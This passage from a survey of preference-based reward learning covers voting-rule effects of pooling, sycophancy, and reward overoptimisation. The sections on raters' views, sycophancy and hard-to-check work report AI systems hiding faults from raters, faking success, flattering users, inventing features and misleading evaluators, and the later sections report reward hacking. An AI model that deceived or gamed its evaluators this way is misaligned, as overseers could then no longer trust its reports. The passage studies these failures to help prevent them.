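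The averaged objective picked the same outcome as a Borda count over the separate models in 98 percent of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95 percent of those with ten. This supports the shortcut but doesn't test whether the separate models were accurate, and visitors gave only about 14 answers each. In a simpler simulation with known preferences, 30 answers per voter produced the right winner 84 percent of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 92 percent.

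The system is a proof of concept that ran on dilemmas from the website, not in a car. Noothigattu and colleagues question whether features such as gender and profession should influence who lives.

### The same question on another day

All three projects assume that people would give much the same answers if asked again later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by asking people to allocate kidneys in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

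The larger of the two studies analysed answers from 52 people. They departed from their own usual choice at most 1 percent of the time on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 12 to 14 percent of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five people answered consistently on all six pairs.

People don't seem to have changed their answers out of haste. On the controversial pairs, they took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. They changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested they valued the two patients about equally. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, so changed answers on such pairs don't by themselves mean the model is wrong.

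Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80 to 83 percent of pairs, depending on the type of model. Models of different people, fitted to all their sessions, agreed on 73 to 78 percent. Models fitted to two sessions from an artificial rater that followed fixed rules perfectly agreed on 89 percent, so more than half of the mismatch within one person may come from having too little data. The rest could come from people changing how they decide or from noise in their choices throughout. In either case, a model of one person's moral views based on a single session is unreliable.

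### What one objective does with disagreement

Asking the same person again can average out their wavering. It can't remove a disagreement between people who each know what they want.

Suppose 60 percent of people gain 1 unit of benefit from option A and nothing from B, while 40 percent gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. Everyone picks the option they like better. A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points above B. But B has the higher average benefit, at 0.4 × 10 = 4 units compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units for A.

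More answers would not help, because everyone would make the same choices whether the minority gained 1,000 units from B or a tenth of a unit. The program also can't distinguish these two groups from a population in which everyone finds the options nearly equal and picks A 60 percent of the time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences raters' choices but is missing from the objective's input. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training the chatbot with a reward model fitted to everyone's choices would therefore make it mention the grants less. This would be slightly more convenient for the majority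 but could do serious harm to students who depend on the grants.

The rater's identity is only one kind of hidden context. If a developer mixes answers from raters who judged helpfulness with answers from raters who judged harmlessness, the standard each rater used is also hidden.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. They also prove that ordinary fitting does recover it when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Disagreement then behaves like the random noise in Thurstone's model. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition, because people differ far more about the grants than about the other topics.

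Numerical ratings would measure average benefit only if everyone used the same scale, and people who want more influence have a reason to exaggerate. Average benefit is also a debatable goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### A vote that nobody called

If raters compare every pair of options equally often, the fitted objective ranks the options as a Borda count would. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for pooled choices with any kind of hidden context. As in the earlier example with three options, each option's total predicted wins under the fitted model equal its actual wins. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins. A voter who ranks an option above three others gives it three wins, which is the same as three Borda points.

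A developer who pools choices is therefore applying a voting rule, usually without having chosen it. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, have long objected to this rule.

The winner can depend on options that have no chance of winning. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, two equal groups of voters rank five options.

| Rank | First group | Second group |
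|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y |
| 2 | u | w |
| 3 | v | x |
| 4 | y | u |
| 5 | w | v |

With one voter from each group, x gets 6 points and y gets 5, so x wins. If u and v drop out, y wins by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind. Every voter ranks u and v below x, but only half rank them below y, so including them helps x more than y. Similarly, a developer could raise one chatbot answer above its rival by adding several slightly worse versions of it to the comparisons.

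Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the second group pretends to rank the options y, w, v, u, x, then x falls to 4 points and y wins with 5. A rater could try this by choosing v or u whenever either is paired with x. Lee and colleagues think such tactics are impractical in their system, because each person's model is used in many decisions that nobody can foresee, but they had not tested this in use.

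An option can lose even though a majority prefers it to each rival, as in Xing's example of raters who overlook some differences. Raters who disagree can produce the same numbers. Suppose 60 percent of people rank A first, 40 percent rank it last, and 88 percent prefer B to C. A majority prefers A to each rival, but B has more points. Some people would call this a fault, while others would prefer B as a compromise because at most 12 percent of people rank it last.

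Pooling also differs from an ordinary election because people don't have equal votes. Someone who answers 500 queries has ten times the influence of someone who answers 50. At Anthropic, about 20 people supplied most of the early comparisons, so they had most of the influence.

### Learning a range of scores

One response to disagreement is to predict a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single number. In the simpler version that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, each option has an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, and

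P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

A large σ means the option's score varies a lot with the hidden context. σ represents disagreement rather than a shortage of answers, so it doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulates.

They tested the idea on choices that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The researchers hid which standard applied to each pair. The text of an answer explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77 percent for harmlessness alone, but 53 percent when the two sets were mixed. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that raters were applying different standards.

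They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The cautious version in the last row of the table uses a score near the bottom of each answer's predicted range instead of the average.

| Reward model | Choices used in training | Preferred the harmful answer | Identified the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
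| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The range helped only when the researchers used its low end. They tested the reward models' scores, not chatbots trained on them.

This approach requires no record of who made each choice, so it protects raters' privacy, but it can show only that people disagree, not who they are. Caution can also be unfair to minorities. It suits jailbreaks, where a strong objection should count for more than some extra helpfulness, but it would probably make the Pell Grant problem worse, because it penalises any answer that divides people.

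*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) fitted a distribution of possible weights to the answers from the earlier kidney survey. Whenever a patient and donor join the exchange, the program draws one set of weights at random and uses it to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. In simulations, the average recipient ranked 3.24 out of 8 on the drawn weights, compared with 3.66 when the program used a single objective and 4.06 when it had no priorities. The new method was almost certain to do best on this measure, because it optimised the same drawn weights. All three versions matched about 62 percent of patients.

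Random draws give minority views influence in proportion to how common they are. But a patient's chance of a transplant then depends partly on whose values the program draws, which might be hard to justify to the patient.

### Separate objectives

When each person can have a different output, a system can learn a separate objective for each of them. But each objective then has to be fitted to one person's answers, which are usually few and, as Boerstler and colleagues found, not entirely stable. The developer also has to record who made each choice, as the Pick-a-Pic app did, and a profile of someone's moral or political choices is more sensitive than a profile of their taste in pictures.

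Kim and colleagues point out that giving each user their own policy would also mean checking each one before release. In the United States, makers of medical exoskeletons (powered frames that help people walk) have to provide software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be impractical to repeat for every user's policy.

Their method, PREC, learns one objective per group instead. It first trains a neural network on the movements in everyone's clips, without using any preferences. It then assigns each user to the group whose objective best explains that user's answers, refits each group's objective, and repeats both steps. Users also have a small influence on the objectives of other groups, which keeps a group with few members from fitting its objective to a handful of noisy answers. The developer chooses the number of groups and trains one policy for each.

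When users gave few and noisy answers about simulated walking robots, PREC did better than both a single shared policy and separate policies for each user on three measures of overall benefit. Users labelled single clips as good or bad, so the experiment doesn't directly test pairwise comparisons. Someone whose preferences fit none of the groups would still get a policy designed for other people.

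Learning a separate objective for each rater doesn't settle a decision that everyone has to share. If two raters disagree about which patient should receive a single kidney, learning both objectives more accurately doesn't determine which patient should get it.

### Explicit votes

For shared decisions, each person's separate objective can serve as a ballot, as it did for 412 Food Rescue. That system used the Borda count, the same rule that pooling produces by accident, but the participants knew the rule and discussed how much influence each group should have. Each person's vote had a set weight, however many queries they answered. The dispatcher could also see how each group had ranked a recipient, which a pooled score would have hidden.

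The process took a year, with four or five individual sessions per participant. Eight people dropped out after the first session or two. Volunteers for such a project need free time, which affects who gets a vote. Almost all of the participants were white. One volunteer trusted the charity less when she learned that its staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most, although she still considered the process fair.

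Larger versions are still simulations. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses Moral Machine data to simulate elections in which 137 countries choose among 100 candidate policies. Each country votes according to 24 learned weights. The researchers excluded countries whose models predicted less than half of their own training answers, but guessing between two outcomes would get about half right. Treating each country as one voter also removes disagreements within it before the vote.

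### The case for one objective

A pooled objective needs the fewest answers from each person, can keep raters anonymous, and gives the developer only one policy to check. It also applies the same priorities to everyone, which matters more when allocating kidneys than when recommending music. Noothigattu and colleagues expect pooling to cancel out much of the noise from careless answers, and they cite an argument that it can also cancel out individual moral mistakes. This works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but pooling would not remove a prejudice that most raters share.

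In Xing's 2026 analysis of Chatbot Arena, using one score per chatbot lost almost no information, which suggests that a single scale can describe a crowd's pooled votes well. That doesn't show how well the scale serves the people in the crowd. A single scale could perfectly fit a population that split 60 to 40 on every question, even though 40 percent of people lost every time.

How much is lost by pooling raters' answers into a single objective depends on why the raters disagree. The contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. That rate could come from close calls that everyone finds hard, or from two groups with opposite views. Asking the same people some of the questions again, as Boerstler and colleagues did, would help to distinguish these explanations. If people change their own answers about as often as they differ from one another,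 pooling loses little. If they keep giving the same answers and still disagree, a single objective has to favour some of them over the others.

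## When people's choices misstate what they want

Raters can agree with one another and give the same answers a week later, yet still choose the option that serves them worse. Repeating the questions reveals careless answers and differences in taste, but it can't reveal a mistake that everyone makes every time, so the system just learns that mistake more precisely from further comparisons of the same kind.

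### What the rater can see

In 2017, a robot that OpenAI was training with human raters learned to place its hand between the camera and an object, which made it appear to grasp the object. Raters couldn't tell from the image how far apart the hand and object were. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. More comparisons from the original view would have reinforced the same behavior.

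*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only part of what happened, considers what could have produced the part they saw, and scores each option by its average value over those possibilities. The rater's choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model, but with these apparent scores in place of the true ones. A program that fits the model in the usual way therefore learns how good each option looks to the rater, and more data does not correct this.

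Suppose an AI assistant is installing software and runs into a fault. Working software is worth 10 points to the user, and broken software is worth −10. The assistant can repair the fault, which causes a delay that subtracts 4 points, or suppress the error message and leave the software broken. The rater reads only the log, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the software has a fault when the log shows no errors.

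| Action | True score | Apparent score |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 |
| Hide the fault | −10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 |

The rater will prefer the hidden fault 88 percent of the time, and a policy trained on such choices will learn to hide faults. Hiding looks worse than repairing only if the rater thinks more than 20 percent of clean logs hide a fault. Lang and colleagues simulated a similar assistant that could keep error messages out of the log. The trained policy switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging at exactly the level of suspicion they had predicted from their theory.

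Raters can also be too suspicious. If they doubt that a silent log means success, the assistant learns to produce long logs to prove that it succeeded, even when the user would rather not have them. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

If the policy that looks best to raters is not truly the best, it provably has at least one of two faults. Compared with a truly best policy that looks worse, it makes raters overestimate it more, or it gives up real value so that they underestimate it less. The proof assumes that what happened completely determines what the rater sees. The result also covers direct preference optimisation. Modelling choices with regret instead of summed reward would not help, because both models assume that the rater saw what happened.

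If developers can't give raters a better view, they can try to include the rater's limited view in the model. Lang and colleagues did this in four simulated cases where the ordinary method had failed, and found the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so it was impossible to infer from the choices how much the rater minded the suppression. The program was also given the simulated raters' exact beliefs. A real developer would have to estimate these beliefs, so giving raters a better view is safer where possible.

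### Agreement and confidence

Even when raters can see the whole answer, they tend to favour one that agrees with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants for sycophancy, or seeking people's approval in unwanted ways. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions when users challenged its correct answers by asking "Are you sure?"

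To find out whether raters had encouraged this behaviour, the researchers analysed 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A model that weighted these features predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

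In another test, crowd workers read 266 messages in which a user stated a misconception. For each, they chose either a reply that corrected the user and explained why or one that convincingly agreed. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply above a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time.

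These agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts. The crowd workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so this test measures how well they resisted a convincing falsehood, not how much they enjoyed being agreed with.

Assertive or wordy answers can also mislead raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved such answers despite their flaws.

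A slight bias in the choices can have a large effect once training optimises for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it 55 percent of the time. The reward model then scores the agreeing answer 0.20 points higher. If the language model agreed with the false belief 20 percent of the time before this training, the best policy afterwards depends on β, the strength of the penalty:

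| β | How often the trained model agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

More comparisons would measure the 55 percent more accurately, but would not change it.

Answers of the same kind vary in score, so the general condition compares the average of e^(r/β) for answers that agree with a false belief and answers that correct it, where r is the reward model's score. Sycophancy increases if the average is higher for the answers that agree. When the penalty is weak (small β), a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can therefore increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. The effect is small if the model hardly ever agreed with the false belief to begin with.

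Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this bias shifted behaviour in every setup they tested. Their remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before training. The developer would still need a way to recognise answers that endorse a false belief.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, and that checking whether they agree with one another doesn't remove it.

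Newer models are still sycophantic. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. Training on comparisons may not be the only cause, because the further training also included imitating written answers. Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began.

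It is less clear how much users mind sycophantic answers. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on sycophancy and found that it does not evaluate how people perceive these answers.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

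The update's extra reward came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers, so the case is not direct evidence against pairwise comparisons. OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem.

But OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, in a type of trial that includes side-by-side comparisons, and the overall results were good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. It has since promised to add such tests, and to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

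In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had already tested a related idea, asking raters for their judgment only after they had seen the consequences.

In one study, researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, supplying 10,000 comparisons for training. In one version, it judged the conversations as soon as they ended. In the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought had the resolution it needed. When the chatbot was trained on immediate judgments, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their real benefit fell.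 The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked.

The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people. They scored the real benefit as −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on delayed judgments |
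|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People at first rated the two chatbots almost equally. According to the theory behind the method, simulated outcomes can help even if they are inaccurate, as long as they are independent of what the chatbot told the customer, so that false optimism earns no reward.

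The evidence is limited because people tested the chatbots but did not supply the training comparisons. A product's features are also easy to simulate, while the consequences of career or medical advice would be much harder and could take years to observe.

### Work that is hard to check

Raters can also make mistakes because checking an answer takes longer than they have. Wen and colleagues measured this on two tasks. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

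The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they used one reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on votes between chatbots in Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because the students mostly relied on simple tests of their own. The last column of the table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

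| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, votes between chatbots | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They worked at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

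*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right, and the language model couldn't learn to answer correctly. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

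Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second row with the full passages, a newer language model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50 percent. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, the model did little better than guessing. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

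The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* that shortened inputs are common where computing power is limited. They had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate raters without time to check a long source. The evaluators' errors do show how people judged these models, but the critique makes them weak evidence about training in which the reward model has enough information to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Both groups still consider the underlying risk plausible.

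More time would help raters. The reading benchmark took its correct answers from three to five people working without a time limit, but doing this for every comparison would be too expensive. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few careful judgments with many cheap ones. A reliable automatic check is better still. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

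AI tools can also help raters by dividing a task into parts, writing tests, pointing out flaws or debating the answer. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tried these tools on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matters most here. A rater could also question the system about what it did, but Lang and colleagues describe getting reliable answers as an unsolved problem.

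### Preferences that the system can change

What people want can change, and the system can cause the change. Better views, more time and delayed judgments don't address this, because they only help people judge which option provides something they already and consistently want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for fast food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction. It isn't obvious which instruction the assistant should follow. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than getting her to eat well.

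In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and gives the first one he sees a score of −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he gives each one after that a score of +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories scores higher than showing him none by the third recommendation. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such theories, even if he came to believe them, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them.

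Most people would side with the original Bob, but the same scores could describe someone who hates exercise until a coach persuades him to try it, and then loves it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the scores alone may not determine whose preferences should count, so someone has to make a moral judgment. The problem resembles disagreement between raters, except that the system can change how many people are on each side.

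They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count:

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Those the person had at the start | Can lock people into old views |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve further |
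| Current ones, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May allow the system to do very little |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Limits what the system can do, and can still reward clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All possible ones, with action only if none of them would prefer inaction | May allow no action at all |

Even a system that uses people's initial preferences may change them. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition would encourage him to become one, and he would then dislike the life he had chosen.

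They consider the usual training of language models closest to the second rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and by then it may have influenced them. Delaying the judgment does not remove this weakness. The customers in the shopping study still wanted the same features when they learned what they had bought. But if a chatbot had persuaded them to stop caring about those features, they could have given it a high rating even after seeing the outcome.

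Developers can't forbid all influence, because tutors and therapy chatbots are meant to change their users. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another in acceptable ways without a general theory of whose preferences should count.

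## When a learned objective fails under optimisation

A learned objective can fail even when raters made every choice sincerely and correctly. The program fits the objective to a limited sample of outputs, and the search then looks for outputs that score higher than any in the sample. Those outputs tend to be unlike the ones raters compared, so they are where the objective is least accurate. Because the search selects the highest scores, it also favours outputs that the objective overrates.

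This selection matters even if the objective is equally accurate everywhere. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a program picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, the winner's score will average about 4.6, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error, even though the errors average zero over all the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when quality and error are both normally distributed, the share of the gain that comes from quality is the variance of quality divided by the total variance, which here is one half.

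In this example, searching over more answers still improves quality, though by less than hoped. Quality would fall only if something else went wrong, most likely if the reward model's errors grew as outputs became less familiar. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher at any length, and the policy will keep adding words after they have stopped helping.

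### High accuracy, bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced this kind of failure in simulated robots. For each task, a program with access to the true objective compared every pair among 324 trajectories, which ranged from expert behaviour to random movement, and made all 52,326 choices without mistakes. They then trained one policy on the objective learned from these choices and another on the true one.

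| Task | Test choices predicted | Success with learned objective | Success with true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned objectives scored these poor policies higher than the successful ones, so the objectives caused the failure, not the training that followed.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed has nothing to do with reaching a target, but it was slightly higher in the better moments of the training data, so the learned objective gave it a small positive weight. Although that weight hardly mattered for ordinary movements, a spinning arm moves much faster than anything in the comparisons, so the speed term outweighed everything else in the objective.

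The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head because its learned objective rewarded moving forward. In nearly all the recorded movements, the spoon had approached from the front, where moving forward also brings it closer to the mouth.

Removing irrelevant measurements such as joint speed greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help the feeding robot, because its misleading measurement, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was necessary for the objective. More data didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers increased the number of comparisons for the reaching task from 780 to 52,326, test accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.6 percent, but the policy's average true score fell from −13 to −43.

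Missing information can cause similar failures. When the learned objective had no measurements of the food, the robot's success rate at feeding dropped from 97 to 4 percent. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true objective succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so the measurements were needed to learn the objective from preferences rather than to perform the task.

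Tien and colleagues looked for tasks that show the problem, so their results don't indicate how common it is. In a simulated running task where the true objective was almost entirely forward speed, the larger datasets produced a roughly correct objective.

### Longer answers

Excessive length is a recurring problem in language models optimised against a learned objective. According to *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on one benchmark.

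Reward models trained to ignore length still tend to give longer answers higher scores. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several methods for removing the bias, and the best left a correlation of 0.47 between score and length. Part of that correlation could be legitimate, since a longer answer may be more complete. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), correcting the scores made no significant difference to the correlation in three tests and raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 in a fourth.

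Methods without a separate reward model have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and related methods, and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### The overoptimisation curve

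OpenAI's summarisation experiment found that people's approval rose and then fell as training continued, but tracing such curves precisely would take a huge number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues, also at OpenAI, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true objective. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of those labels. Then they optimised answers against a small model and used the large one to measure the true score.

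They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The researchers measured how far each method had moved from the original policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The true scores followed two simple curves, with constants a and b that the researchers fitted to the results:

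best-of-n: true score = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(a − b · ln d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly errors reduce it. For example, with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the first curve gives a true score of d(1 − 0.25d).

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
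| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The true score peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. With best-of-n, the score declines slowly because the distance grows slowly with n. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, whatever the constants. The formula probably doesn't hold very close to d = 0.

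Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the original than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

With larger reward models, the true score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, the reward models barely did better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times brought no improvement, while collecting four times as many did. The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance.

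One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Its top-scoring answer out of 100 described a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge and the large reward model scored much lower. Its top-scoring answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and even the large model scored that above the sponge. The large model, which stood in for the true objective, therefore had its own flaws, and the curves show the gap between two reward models, not between a reward model and people.

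*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curves also fits direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's judgments used as the true score. This answered a question that the method's inventors had left open in 2023.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the gain grows roughly in proportion to

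√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The policy could safely move further while K is below ln M, but above that, further optimisation mostly exploits errors. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies raising K by only ln 2, or about 0.7. If the gain followed the formula exactly, 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by only 40 percent.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √(ln M) explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak scores. The trend held when they added realistic noise that changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on ln M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for the square root. The researchers selected and reweighted existing answers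 but did not train policies.

### What theory can promise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a developer can optimise a proxy, an objective that stands in for the true one, without the risk of making things worse. They call a proxy hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. As long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, a proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. Although it ignores the kitchen, it never scores one list above another that the owner values more.

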